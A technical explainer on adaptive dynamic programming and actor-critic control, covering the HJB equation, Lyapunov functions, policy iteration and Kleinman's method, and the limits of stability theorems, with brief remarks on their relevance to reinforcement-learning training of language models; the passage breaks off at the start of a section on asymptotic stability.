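# Adaptive dynamic programming as a model for neural-network policies, and where its stability guarantees stop

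## Background on optimal control, critics, actors and the meanings of stability

Adaptive dynamic programming (ADP) is a family of methods for learning to control a system, such as a robot arm or a chemical plant, from data the system produces as it runs. The controller has two learned parts: a critic, which estimates the total future cost from each state of the system, and an actor, which uses that estimate to choose actions. ADP grew out of optimal control, the branch of engineering mathematics that looks for the way to steer a system that minimizes a total cost. It overlaps with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control* (Wallace and Si, 2023) uses the two names interchangeably. *Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues,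 2018) reserves "ADP" for the control-theoretic work, whose main concern is stability.

An engineer who lets a controller learn on a running machine needs some assurance that the machine will remain stable while it learns, and parts of the ADP literature prove this under stated conditions. For reinforcement learning in general, Buşoniu and colleagues judged in 2018 that stability was still largely an open question. Large language models are now trained partly with reinforcement learning, and some of this training uses an actor and a critic, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO). Whether an ADP theorem applies to that training depends on the theorem's assumptions, most of which already appear in the simplest control problems.

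### State, action, cost and policy

The MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) use the example of a brick of unit mass that slides without friction along a line. The brick's state is its position q and velocity v, which are enough to predict its motion under any given force. The action is a horizontal force u. The task is to bring the brick to rest at q = 0. The running cost, q² + v² + u², accrues at every instant and penalizes distance from the target, speed and effort.

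A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state. For this cost the best policy is u = −q − √3v, and the total future cost under it is

V(q, v) = √3q² + 2qv + √3v².

From rest at q = 1, the total is √3, or about 1.73, and the policy pushes the brick toward the target with a force of 1. If the brick starts at the same place but is already moving toward the target at speed 1, the total drops to about 1.46, and the policy brakes with a force of 0.73 away from the target. V is the problem's value function. A critic built from the basis functions q², qv and v² would have to learn only three weights here, and an actor only two.

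### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Most ADP theorems concern systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, f the motion of the system when left alone, and g the effect of the action. For the brick, f is (v, 0) and g is (0, 1). The running cost is Q(x) + uᵀRu. Q is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and R is a symmetric positive definite matrix that sets the price of effort.

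The optimal value function satisfies an equation that follows from splitting the future into the next instant and everything after it. During a short time dt the controller pays the running cost times dt. The system then arrives at a slightly different state, from which the least possible remaining cost is, by definition, the value of V there. Hence

V(x) = min over u of { [Q(x) + uᵀRu] dt + V(x + [f(x) + g(x)u] dt) }.

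If V is smooth, the last term is approximately V(x) + ∇V(x)ᵀ[f(x) + g(x)u] dt, where ∇V is the gradient of V, the vector of its slopes in each direction of the state. V(x) now stands on both sides and cancels. Dividing by dt leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

0 = min over u of { Q(x) + uᵀRu + ∇V(x)ᵀ[f(x) + g(x)u] }.

The expression in braces is quadratic in u, so its minimum lies where its derivative, 2Ru + g(x)ᵀ∇V(x), is zero. That gives the optimal control:

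u* = −½ R⁻¹ g(x)ᵀ ∇V(x).

The gradient points toward states with higher future cost, and the minus sign turns the action the other way. The factor gᵀ keeps only the part of the gradient that the action can influence, and R⁻¹ weakens the response where effort is expensive. For the brick the formula gives −½(2q + 2√3v), which is the policy above. Putting u* back into the HJB equation removes the minimization and leaves an equation in V alone:

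0 = Q + ∇Vᵀf − ¼ ∇VᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇V.

Checking a candidate V against this equation takes only differentiation, but finding V is much harder because it means solving a nonlinear partial differential equation with as many dimensions as the state.

The derivation also needs V to have a gradient everywhere, but a small change to the brick problem produces a V that does not. Suppose the force may not exceed 1 in either direction and the only cost is the time taken to reach the target. The best policy is then to push as hard as possible toward the target and, at the right moment, brake as hard as possible. Tedrake derives the time to the target under this policy and finds it continuous but not smooth. The HJB equation holds wherever the gradient exists, but the usual theorem that a solution must be optimal no longer applies. Tedrake adds that optimal value functions often have such kinks.

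### Lyapunov functions

Optimality and stability are different properties, linked by the Lyapunov function. Tedrake introduces it with a pendulum slowed by friction. The pendulum's motion has no simple formula, but its energy falls whenever it moves, and we can use this to prove that it comes to rest. A Lyapunov function generalizes the energy. It is a smooth function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory.

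The optimal value function qualifies almost at once. With the optimal action in place, the HJB equation reads

0 = Q(x) + u*ᵀRu* + ∇V(x)ᵀ[f(x) + g(x)u*], and the last term is the rate of change of V along the trajectory, so

dV/dt = −[Q(x) + u*ᵀRu*] < 0 away from the target.

The remaining cost decreases at a rate exactly equal to the running cost. The argument depends on the running cost being positive everywhere except at the target, and on future costs not being discounted.

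A Lyapunov proof often establishes stability only within a limited region. For the one-variable system ẋ = −x + x³, the Lyapunov function ½x² changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative only while x lies between −1 and 1. A state that starts at 0.9 returns to zero, but one that starts at 1.1 grows without bound. If an unknown constant push of up to a quarter acts on the same system, Tedrake shows that a state that starts within about 0.82 of zero stays within that distance, though it need not reach zero. Many ADP theorems end in a guarantee of this weaker type, called "uniformly ultimately bounded", in which the state enters some fixed neighbourhood of the target and remains there.

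### Policy iteration and the two-network design

Policy iteration avoids solving the HJB equation in one go. It starts from an admissible policy, which Wallace and Si define as a continuous policy that takes no action at the target, stabilizes the system on a chosen region, and has finite cost from every starting point in it. The first step evaluates the current policy μ by solving

0 = Q + μᵀRμ + ∇Vᵀ[f + gμ], with V = 0 at the target.

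Since μ is given, this equation is linear in V, whereas the HJB equation contains a product of gradients. The second step replaces μ by −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V, the optimal-control formula applied to the value function just found, and the cycle repeats. If the starting policy is admissible and every step is exact, each new policy is also admissible and its cost is no higher than the last, and the sequence converges to the optimum. Doing nothing is not an admissible starting policy for a brick that is already moving, because the brick slides forever at infinite cost and the evaluation step has no finite solution.

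Even the linear equation can seldom be solved exactly for a nonlinear system, and f and g may be unknown. Paul Werbos proposed learning the solution instead. His 1998 paper *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* traces the idea to his 1968 article, which suggested building a learning machine by approximating dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method of solving a decision problem by separating the next step from the rest. His 1972 Harvard thesis proposal contained a flowchart with a critic network for the value function and an action network for the policy. A third network, the model, predicts how the system responds, so that the critic's slopes can pass back through it to the action network. The thesis committee had him write about backpropagation, the algorithm that computes such slopes, and he published the control designs between 1977 and 1981. The word "critic" comes from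 a 1973 paper by Bernard Widrow.

Werbos explains the purpose of the critic with the example of a fisherman who must catch a monthly quota from a lake. After a small dieback he misses the quota, so he fishes harder the next month. He meets the quota but depletes the stock, and has to fish harder still, until the fish die out. Like the fisherman, much of classical adaptive control minimizes the error at the next time step. Werbos's design replaces that error with the critic's estimate of all future cost and keeps the rest of the controller, even the computer code, the same.

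### Werbos's test of critic update rules

The design works only if the critic learns the right function. The basic update rule, heuristic dynamic programming (HDP), compares two estimates at each step. With U for the cost just paid and V̂ for the critic's output, the error is

e = U + V̂(next state) − V̂(current state),

and the rule changes the weights so as to move V̂(current state) toward U + V̂(next state). It treats that target as a fixed number, although the target depends on the same weights, so each correction also shifts what the critic is aiming at. Temporal-difference learning, the standard critic rule in reinforcement learning, is a special case. Two more elaborate rules, DHP and GDHP, train on the slopes of the value function. Each of the three also has a "Galerkin" variant, which follows the gradient of the whole squared error and so takes the movement of the target into account.

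Werbos examined these rules under favourable conditions: a linear system, a quadratic cost, a fixed policy, infinitely small learning steps, and a critic for which some setting of the weights was exactly correct. He required that, with random noise in the system, a critic that already has the correct weights should on average keep them. He also required that, without noise, whatever states the critic sees and in whatever order (he compared this to learning from "a movie made by a devil"), some positive quadratic function of the weight error should never increase.

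None of the established rules met both requirements. HDP, DHP and GDHP have the correct equilibrium, but for almost every linear system no quadratic function of the required kind exists. The main exceptions are systems whose matrix is symmetric, which are rare in practice. These rules are vulnerable because their training target changes as the critic learns. The target includes the critic's estimate for the next state, so an error there affects the estimate for the current state. An adversarial sequence of data can keep repeating the transitions that spread errors while leaving out those that would correct them. The Galerkin variants meet the stability requirement but converge to the wrong weights in almost every noisy system. Noise in the next state adds to the squared error, and a rule that minimizes the whole squared error can reduce that contribution by distorting the critic.

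Werbos calls his criterion "far more stringent than we need in practice", and the absence of a quadratic Lyapunov function does not prove that the weights diverge. He conjectures that HDP is stable for some systems close to symmetric ones. He names one existing method that satisfies both requirements, the two-sample method, and proposes new rules that also satisfy them. As a fallback, he suggests keeping the established rules and proving that they are stable when the data come from a suitable probability distribution. This had already been proved for temporal-difference learning in critics that store one value per state in a table, provided the examples come from the process under study.

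### Decision processes and text generation

Reinforcement learning usually states the same problem in discrete steps, as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, the policy picks an action a, the system moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and a reward r arrives. Reward is cost with the sign reversed, so the aim is now to maximize. The value function of a policy satisfies the Bellman equation,

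V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ],

and for the optimal value function one takes the best action on the right-hand side. This is the split from which the HJB equation came, with a whole step in place of an instant. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Control engineers usually set the discount factor γ to 1. Buşoniu and colleagues point out that with a smaller γ, the value function may not be a Lyapunov function, and an optimal policy may be unstable. Discounting can keep the total cost finite even when the state grows without limit. Suppose the state starts at a nonzero number x and doubles at every step, and each step costs the square of the state. With γ = 0.2, each discounted cost is 0.8 times the one before, so the total is 5x². With γ = 1, the total would be infinite, so the instability would show in the cost.

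Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. The policy gives a probability to each action, and the program samples actions and observes what follows. It then changes the parameters along

∇ log π(a|s) × (return obtained − return expected),

averaged over many samples, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Actions that turned out better than expected become more likely, and the others less so. A critic can supply the expected return. The method needs no gradient with respect to the state and no knowledge of f or g, and for that reason it also works where the actions are words.

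Text generation by a language model fits this framework. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) produced so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the network's probability distribution over its vocabulary. The transition appends the chosen token to the text, so if nothing else adds text, all the randomness comes from the policy. The episode ends with a stop token or at a length limit, and in the simplest case the only reward is a score for the finished answer. If that score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then without discounting the value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly.

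Several parts of the control problem have no counterpart in text generation. The states are strings of symbols, so the value function has no gradient with respect to the state, and the formula for u* cannot be applied. The text only grows, so there is no resting state to return to. The Lyapunov argument also fails, even with γ = 1, because it needs a cost at every moment away from the target. With no reward before the end, the Bellman equation makes the value of the current text equal to the average value of the text one token later, however good the model is. In a search for the shortest route on a map, by contrast, every optimal move lowers the remaining cost until it is zero at the goal, as *Lyapunov functions in planning* describes.

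### Three meanings of "stability"

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers often mean different things by stability. For engineers, it is a property of the closed loop, the system and controller running together. Buşoniu and colleagues describe it informally as containment, meaning that a state that starts near the target stays near it. One can also require that the state eventually settles. If the controller learns while it runs, the state must stay near the target throughout, including the early period when the critic is still wrong.

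In machine learning, "stability" often means that the weights, or the policy they define, converge during learning instead of oscillating or diverging. Buşoniu and colleagues reserve the word "convergence" for this. Neither kind of stability implies the other. In the doubling example, a critic could converge to 5x² while the state grows without bound. Conversely, any fixed policy u = −k₁q − k₂v with positive k₁ and k₂ brings the brick to rest, so an actor with the wrong weights can still control it well. Once the brick has stopped, q and v are both zero, and the data provide no further information for correcting those weights. When practitioners call a language model's training run unstable, they usually mean that it fails to converge, since the text has no target to settle around.

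People also call a policy stable, or robust, when it behaves well in situations that its training did not include. Convergence on the training data does not establish this kind of stability, and a Lyapunov proof covers only the region and dynamics for which it was derived. Buşoniu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Rajeswaran and co-workers that used common deep reinforcement learning benchmarks. In that study, policies with simpler function approximators learned faster and were more robust than neural-network policies, which overfitted to the starting states used in training and did poorly from others.

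## A linear system where policy iteration provably works

Policy iteration is easy to follow by hand on a system with one state variable and one action:

ẋ = x + u, with running cost x² + u².

Without control, this system is unstable. A state that starts at 1 reaches 2.7 after one unit of time and 7.4 after two. A linear policy has the form u = −kx, where the gain k sets the strength of the feedback. The closed loop is then ẋ = −(k − 1)x, so the state shrinks to zero if k is above 1 and grows if k is below 1.

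For a gain above 1, x² shrinks at the rate 2(k − 1), while the controller pays (1 + k²)x² at each instant. The total cost from x is therefore px², with

p = (1 + k²) / (2(k − 1)).

This is the evaluation step. The improvement step uses the optimal-control formula, −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V. Here R and g are both 1 and the slope of px² is 2px, so the new policy is u = −px and the new gain is p. The critic has one weight, p, and the actor has one weight, k. Policy iteration repeatedly computes p from k and uses it as the next k.

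From k = 3, the successive values of p are 2.5, 2.41667 and 2.41422. They approach 1 + √2, about 2.41421, which is the exact optimum. With V = px², the HJB equation for this problem reduces to

0 = 1 + 2p − p²,

a one-variable case of what control engineers call the Riccati equation. Its roots are 1 + √2 and 1 − √2.

The convergence is easier to understand in terms of s = k − 1, the rate at which the state decays. The update becomes s_new = ½(s + 2/s), which is the ancient rule for finding the square root of 2 by averaging a guess with 2 divided by the guess. The error obeys

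s_new − √2 = (s − √2)² / (2s).

If s is positive, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so the next decay rate is at least √2 and the new policy also stabilizes the system. From then on, s can only fall toward √2, and the cost falls with it. The formula squares the error at each step, so the error in the three values of p above shrinks quickly, from 0.086 to 0.0025 to 0.000002.

### Starting from a gain that is too weak

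If policy iteration starts from k = 0.5, the initial controller halves the state's growth rate but does not stabilize the system. The formula for p gives −1.25. Using this value as the next gain pushes the state away from zero and raises the growth rate to 2.25. The next values of p are −0.569 and −0.422, and the sequence converges to 1 − √2, about −0.414, which is the other root of the Riccati equation. The final controller makes the state grow at a rate of 1.41, faster than with no control.

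A negative total cost is impossible here, because the running cost is never negative. The error comes from using the formula where it does not hold. From x = 1, the cost paid up to time T is

p(1 − e^(−2(k−1)T)).

For k above 1, the exponential term decays to zero and the cost approaches p. For k = 0.5, the exponential grows, and the cost up to time T is 1.25(e^T − 1), which has no finite limit. The formula for p omits the growing term and gives −1.25. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, excludes such cases by definition. He calls a policy stable if its cost is finite from every state, and he allows only the cost function of a stable policy to be used in an improvement step.

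Learning from data would not correct the mistake. Over any time interval, this controller's accumulated cost equals p times the drop in x², with p exactly −1.25. A critic trained to satisfy that relation would fit every measurement perfectly and settle on the wrong value function. An engineer watching only the training error and weight convergence would see nothing wrong. The negative sign of p does show the problem, because in a linear system with a positive running cost, the evaluation equation has a positive solution only if the gain stabilizes the system.

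### Kleinman's algorithm and Newton's method

The same procedure works for linear systems of any size, ẋ = Ax + Bu with running cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The policy is u = −Kx, where K is now a matrix of gains, and its value function is xᵀPx. Each round solves

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) + Q + KᵀRK = 0

for P and then sets the new K to R⁻¹BᵀP. The equation for P is a Lyapunov equation, the matrix form of the evaluation step.

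This is Kleinman's algorithm, published in 1968. *Data-Driven Policy Iteration Without an Initial Stabilizing Policy* (Wu and Zhu, 2026) restates his theorem, which assumes that some gain stabilizes the system and that any motion that doesn't affect the cost dies out by itself. If the first gain stabilizes the system, all later gains do too, no iteration raises the cost from any starting state, and the gains converge to the optimum. *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Pang, Bian and Jiang, 2020) notes that Kleinman also observed that the convergence is quadratic.

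Kleinman's algorithm is Newton's method applied to the Riccati equation. To find where a function F is zero, Newton's method draws the tangent at the current guess and moves to the point where the tangent crosses zero. For F(p) = 1 + 2p − p² the slope is 2(1 − p), and the step is

p − F(p)/F′(p) = (1 + p²) / (2(p − 1)),

which is the update above.

The graph of F is a parabola that peaks at p = 1, exactly where a gain stops stabilizing the system. A tangent drawn to the right of the peak crosses zero at or beyond the right-hand root, and later steps close in on that root from above. A tangent drawn to the left of the peak leads to the left-hand root in the same way, and the tangent at the peak is horizontal, so it never crosses zero. Newton's method normally needs a starting point close to the solution, but Feitzinger, Hylla and Sachs explain in *Inexact Kleinman–Newton Method for Riccati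 Equations* (2009) that any stabilizing starting point works because the Riccati equation is quadratic.

Policy iteration can still start slowly. From k = 1.1, which barely stabilizes the example, the gain jumps to 11.05, then falls to 6.12, 3.76 and 2.74. Benner and Byers (1998), in *An Exact Line Search Method for Solving Generalized Continuous-Time Algebraic Riccati Equations*, built a two-variable case in which the first step raises the error in the Riccati equation from about 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁷, and Newton's method then needs 20 rounds to bring it back down. To avoid this, they rescale each step by the factor between 0 and 2 that minimizes the remaining error. They prove that every factor in that range keeps the system stable, and in a one-variable problem the rescaled first step gives the exact solution. They also warn that a poor starting guess can make Newton's method converge to a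 solution that does not stabilize the system, as happened from k = 0.5.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), policy iteration for Markov decision processes is also Newton's method, but applied to a function with kinks where the best action switches. If the process has finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, every policy has a finite value, and policy iteration can start from any policy.

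### Finding an admissible start

An engineer who knows A and B can compute a stabilizing gain by standard methods, but ADP is most useful when the engineer doesn't know them. *Policy Iterations for Reinforcement Learning Problems in Continuous Time and Space* (Lee and Sutton, 2017) calls the requirement of an initial stabilizing policy contradictory for a method meant to work with only partial knowledge of the dynamics, because such a policy is hard or even impossible to find without that knowledge. For nonlinear systems, the search also takes a lot of computation, as *Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees* (2025) notes.

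Wu and Zhu compare several ways around the problem. Value iteration starts from a guess at the value function instead of a policy. Applied to the example, it adds a small multiple of 1 + 2p − p² to p at each round, so p rises from 0 toward 1 + √2. It needs small steps and usually converges more slowly than Newton's method. Homotopy methods start with an artificial system that is easy to stabilize, such as ẋ = −x + u, and gradually change it into the real one, keeping a stabilizing policy at every stage.

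Wu and Zhu evaluate policies over a limited time T, during which every policy has a finite cost. In the example, the gain 0.5 has a cost of 1.25(e^T − 1) from x = 1, and the next gain equals this cost. For T = 1 it is 2.15, which stabilizes the system. For T = 0.5 it is only 0.81, which is too weak. Their method therefore tests the gain it finds and increases T if no gain passes. It also solves the problem for a slightly more unstable system than the real one, to leave a safety margin. When the system is unknown, the test uses measured data.

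These methods can be computed without an admissible initial policy, but a machine that learns while it runs must still not fail during learning. Wallace and Si make this point about a continuous-time form of value iteration, whose designers suggest resetting the state whenever it leaves the permitted region. A real machine can't be reset this way during operation, so in practice an engineer will probably need an admissible policy anyway.

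### The theorem for nonlinear systems

For nonlinear systems ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u with running cost Q(x) + uᵀRu, Wallace and Si restate an exact counterpart of Kleinman's result. It concerns a bounded region around the target. If the assumptions listed below hold there, then:

- every policy in the sequence is admissible on the region;
- the cost never rises from one policy to the next, from any state in the region;
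- the value functions and the policies converge uniformly to the optimal ones, meaning that the largest error anywhere in the region goes to zero;
- the set of starting states from which the policy brings the system to the target never shrinks.

The core of the argument is short. Let V be the value function of the current policy μ, and let μ′ be the improved policy. Substituting the improvement formula into the evaluation equation gives the rate at which V changes when μ′ controls the system:

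dV/dt = −Q − μ′ᵀRμ′ − (μ − μ′)ᵀR(μ − μ′).

Every term on the right is zero or negative, and −Q is strictly negative away from the target, so the old value function is a Lyapunov function for the new policy. Adding up both sides over time shows that the new policy's cost is lower than V by the accumulated size of the last term. In the example, the last term for the step from k = 3 to k = 2.5 is −0.25x². Starting from x = 1, this accumulates to a cost reduction of 0.0833, which is the difference between 2.5 and 2.41667. The argument fails when starting from k = 0.5, because −1.25x² is not positive and so can't be a Lyapunov function.

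The theorem rests on four assumptions.

1. Lipschitz dynamics. The functions f and g do not change over time, and f is zero at the target. A small change in the state changes f and g by at most a fixed multiple of that change, which rules out jumps such as impacts. The action enters linearly and its cost is quadratic, so the improvement step always has a solution. For discrete-time systems without this structure, Granzotto, Lindamulage De Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Policy iteration*, give an example in which the improvement step has no solution and the algorithm cannot continue, although the example meets commonly used assumptions.

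2. Known, positive definite cost. The designer knows Q and R, the running cost is positive everywhere except at the target, and the total cost is undiscounted. Suppose the example charged only for effort, u². The cheapest policy would then be to do nothing while the state grows. Policy iteration from k = 3 would converge to a gain of 2, which is the cheapest way to stabilize the system but not the optimum. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2017) analyses a discrete-time version of this failure. With discounting, even the optimum can be unstable. If a cost at time t counts for only e^(−3t) of its size, policy iteration from k = 0.5 converges to the true discounted optimum, a gain of 0.618, under which the state still grows. Lee and Sutton's theory of policy iteration covers such problems and needs no stabilizing start, but for the same reason its policies need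 not stabilize the system.

3. Admissible start. The first policy is admissible, as defined earlier, on the whole region.

4. Exact evaluation. Each round solves the evaluation equation exactly, at every state in the region, and the solution has a continuous gradient. In Wallace and Si's statement the gradient's existence follows from the other assumptions, but it fails in some problems outside them, such as the minimum-time brick. An approximate critic does not meet this assumption. For linear systems, Pang and colleagues prove that Kleinman's algorithm tolerates small errors. If Q is positive definite, then from any stabilizing gain there is an error level below which all later gains stabilize the system and the cost ends up within a chosen distance of the optimum. The permitted error depends on the starting gain and on the accuracy required.

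## An online actor-critic with a stability theorem, and a disputed extension

The guarantees for policy iteration depend on solving the evaluation equation exactly before each improvement, but a controller that learns on a running machine can't pause to do this. Vamvoudakis and Lewis (2010), in *Online actor–critic algorithm to solve the continuous-time infinite horizon optimal control problem*, adjust the critic and the actor continuously while the system moves, instead of alternating between evaluation and improvement. The actor therefore always relies on a critic that is somewhat wrong about the current policy. Under their theorem, the system state and both sets of weights still stay bounded. Vamvoudakis's doctoral thesis, *Online Learning Algorithms for Differential Dynamic Games and Optimal Control* (2011), presents the algorithm with its full proof.

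The system is again ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u with running cost Q(x) + uᵀRu. The designer knows f, g, Q and R, so the two networks learn only the solution of the HJB equation.

### The critic's update law

The critic is a weighted sum of N basis functions, V̂(x) = Ŵ₁ᵀφ(x), where φ(x) lists the basis functions and Ŵ₁ their current weights. On a bounded region Ω around the target, the optimal value function equals Wᵀφ(x) + ε(x), where W is the vector of ideal weights and ε is the part that the basis cannot represent. Vamvoudakis assumes that the value function is smooth. A version of the Weierstrass approximation theorem then guarantees that, with suitable basis functions, both ε and its gradient shrink to zero on Ω as N grows.

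Let σ = ∇φ(x)[f(x) + g(x)u], the rate at which the basis functions change along the trajectory. If the critic is right about the current policy, its estimate of the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the controller pays. The Bellman error

e = Q(x) + uᵀRu + σᵀŴ₁

is then zero. The critic's law reduces the square of this error:

dŴ₁/dt = −a₁ σe / (1 + σᵀσ)²,

where a₁ is the learning rate. The denominator moderates the corrections when the state is far from the target and σ is large. In particular, the vector σ̄ = σ/(1 + σᵀσ), which appears throughout the proof, is never longer than ½.

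This law follows the full gradient of the squared error, as Werbos's Galerkin variants do. Noise biases those variants, but the systems here have no noise, so the bias does not arise.

### Persistence of excitation

The law can still stop short of the right answer, even with one weight and a perfect basis. Take the one-variable system ẋ = x + u under the fixed policy u = −3x, whose value function is 2.5x². With the single basis function x², σ is −4x² and the critic's law becomes

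dŴ₁/dt = a₁ · 16x⁴/(1 + 16x⁴)² · (2.5 − Ŵ₁).

The weight always moves toward 2.5, but the corrections fade as the policy brings the state to zero. From x = 1, with a₁ = 1 and an initial weight of 0, the weight rises to 0.28 and stays there. Starting farther from zero hardly helps, since the final weight never exceeds 0.30. With a₁ = 10 and x = 1, the weight stops at 1.73.

Persistence of excitation rules this out. The condition requires a time window T and positive constants β₁ and β₂ such that, for every t,

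β₁I ≤ ∫ σ̄σ̄ᵀ dτ ≤ β₂I, with the integral running from t to t + T,

where I is the identity matrix. At each instant the data carry information about the weights in one direction only, the direction of σ̄. The lower bound means that within every window the data cover all N directions by at least a minimum amount. With one weight, σ̄ merely has to keep returning to nonzero values. The brick's critic has three weights, for q², qv and v², so the brick must move in such a way that no fixed combination of the three rates of change stays near zero.

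For a fixed admissible policy and persistently exciting data, Vamvoudakis proves that the critic's weight error shrinks exponentially until it is within a multiple of the approximation error. The multiple increases as β₁ decreases, so weak excitation permits a larger final error.

This condition conflicts with the controller's purpose, because σ is zero once the state settles at the target. In his simulations, Vamvoudakis adds a small probing noise to the action and switches it off once the weights converge. In his stability proof, the action is the actor's output alone, without the noise.

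### The actor's update law

The actor applies the optimal-control formula with weights of its own:

u = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇φ(x)ᵀŴ₂.

The ideal actor weights are the same W as for the critic, so the obvious design would copy Ŵ₁ into the actor at every moment. Vamvoudakis keeps the two sets apart and gives the actor an unusual law, chosen to make the stability proof work:

dŴ₂/dt = −a₂ [ F₂Ŵ₂ − F₁σ̄ᵀŴ₁ − ¼ D(x)Ŵ₂ · σᵀŴ₁/(1 + σᵀσ)² ].

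D(x) is ∇φ g R⁻¹gᵀ∇φᵀ, which measures how strongly the action can influence each basis function. The designer chooses the tuning parameters F₁ and F₂. The F₂ term pulls the actor's weights toward zero, and the F₁ term brings in the critic's estimate. The last term multiplies actor weights by critic weights and is there only to cancel a troublesome term in the proof.

### Uniform ultimate boundedness

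The theorem applies to these two laws under the assumptions already mentioned: a smooth value function, a positive definite cost, persistently exciting data, and bounds on g, the basis functions and the approximation error. It also requires suitable values of F₁ and F₂. Under these conditions, there is a number N₀ such that the state and the two weight errors are uniformly ultimately bounded (UUB) whenever there are more than N₀ basis functions.

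For the state, UUB means that from any start in some bounded set, the state comes within a distance B of the target in finite time and stays there. "Ultimately" means that the state may be farther away before then, and "uniformly" means that the time it takes does not depend on when the run begins.

Suppose ẋ = −x + w, where w is an unknown disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The function ½x² decreases whenever |x| > 0.1, so for any bound greater than 0.1, |x| eventually falls below that bound and stays there, wherever the state starts.

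UUB doesn't restrict how the state behaves inside the radius B, where it may oscillate or settle in the wrong place, so the guarantee is more useful the smaller B is. Under practical asymptotic stability, a stronger property, the designer can make the radius as small as desired by adjusting the design. De Priester and Sanfelice (2026) study this property in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

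### The combined Lyapunov function

The proof follows a single quantity that adds the optimal value function to the squared errors of both networks:

L = V(x) + ‖W̃₁‖²/(2a₁) + ‖W̃₂‖²/(2a₂),

where W̃₁ = W − Ŵ₁ and W̃₂ = W − Ŵ₂. If L decreases whenever it is large, neither the state nor the weights can grow without limit.

Apart from small terms due to ε, the first part changes at the rate

dV/dt = −Q − ¼WᵀDW + ½WᵀDW̃₂.

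The first two terms are the negative of the optimal policy's running cost, as in the Lyapunov argument for the optimal value function. The third is the effect of the actor's error. In the one-variable example, the ideal weight is 2.414 and the three terms add up to 4.83(1 − Ŵ₂)x², so V falls as long as the actor's weight Ŵ₂ is above 1, the same threshold as before for a stabilizing gain.

The critic's law contributes −(σ̄ᵀW̃₁)², which can only help. It also contributes an unwanted term, because the critic learns from the actor's current behaviour while L measures the critic's distance from the optimum. With the ideal critic weights, the Bellman error under the current actor is ¼W̃₂ᵀDW̃₂, again apart from approximation error. For u = −3x this is 0.343x². The critic's weight is moving toward 2.5, the correct value for that policy, but L measures its error from the optimal weight, 2.414.

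Multiplied by the critic's own error, this produces a term that is cubic in the weight errors. When the errors are large, a cubic term can outweigh any quadratic one, so the negative terms could not control it. The last term of the actor's law cancels it. Everything left is at most quadratic, and with Z = (x, σ̄ᵀW̃₁, W̃₂) it satisfies

dL/dt ≤ −m‖Z‖² + d‖Z‖ + c.

Here m is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on F₁, F₂, D and the ideal weights, and the designer must choose F₁ and F₂ so that m is positive. Since W is unknown in advance, this takes at least an upper bound on its size. The constants d and c collect the terms that do not vanish with the errors, including those from ε. The right-hand side is negative whenever

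‖Z‖ > d/(2m) + √(d²/(4m²) + c/m).

For example, if m = 1, d = 0.2 and c = 0.03, the radius is 0.3. L must fall outside this residual ball but may rise inside it, so the proof's final bound is the smallest level set of L that contains the ball.

### Where the assumptions enter

The inequality bounds only σ̄ᵀW̃₁, which depends on the part of the critic's error W̃₁ that lies along the current σ̄. An error orthogonal to every σ̄ in the data would leave σ̄ᵀW̃₁ at zero. Persistence of excitation rules this out by requiring σ̄ to keep varying across all directions. If σ̄ᵀW̃₁ then stays small throughout, W̃₁ must be small too.

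The region Ω must be compact (bounded and including its boundary). The bounds on ε hold only in Ω, and a polynomial critic that fits well there may be badly wrong outside it. The argument is therefore valid only while the state remains in Ω. To keep it there, the run must start in a level set of L whose states all lie within Ω, and the final level set must also fit inside Ω. Vamvoudakis does not calculate how large the initial errors may be.

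Unlike the policy-iteration theorem, this theorem does not list an admissible starting policy among its conditions, but a bad initial actor is still dangerous. In the one-variable example, if the actor weight starts at 0.5, V rises until the weight passes 1, and the state may leave Ω before then.

The critic needs "sufficiently many" basis functions because replacing V with Wᵀφ leaves a residual in the HJB equation. With more than N₀ basis functions, the residual stays below a chosen tolerance everywhere on Ω. The approximation theorem guarantees that N₀ exists, but the proof gives no way to calculate it. Duan, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Generalized Policy Iteration for Optimal Control in Continuous Time* that linear critics usually need many hand-designed basis functions, and they use deep networks instead.

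Adding basis functions reduces the contribution of ε to d and c, but it does not shrink the residual ball to a point. If the state is at the target and all the actor's weights are zero, the state does not move, σ is zero, and neither law changes any weight, so L stays constant. Since L must fall everywhere outside the ball, this point lies inside it. The actor's error there is W, so the radius is at least ‖W‖ however many basis functions the critic has. Persistence of excitation rules out a run that stays at this point, but the inequality for dL/dt does not depend on that condition.

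In the one-variable example, the radius is therefore at least 2.414, so the bound allows actor weights below 1, which fail to stabilize the system. The theorem limits how far the weights can be from the optimum but doesn't establish that the final actor is good. In the simulations in Vamvoudakis's thesis, the weights finished much closer to the optimum than the bound requires.

### The claim of asymptotic stability

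Engineers prefer asymptotic stability, in which a state that starts near the target stays near it and converges to it. Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha, in *Asymptotically-Stable Adaptive-Optimal Control Algorithm with Saturating Actuators and Relaxed Persistence of Excitation*, present a theorem in which the state and both weight errors converge to zero. The actions have a limit ū in each direction, as in real motors and valves, and a modified cost of effort accounts for this limit. The dynamics are again known. Two additions to the algorithm are supposed to remove the obstacles in the earlier result.

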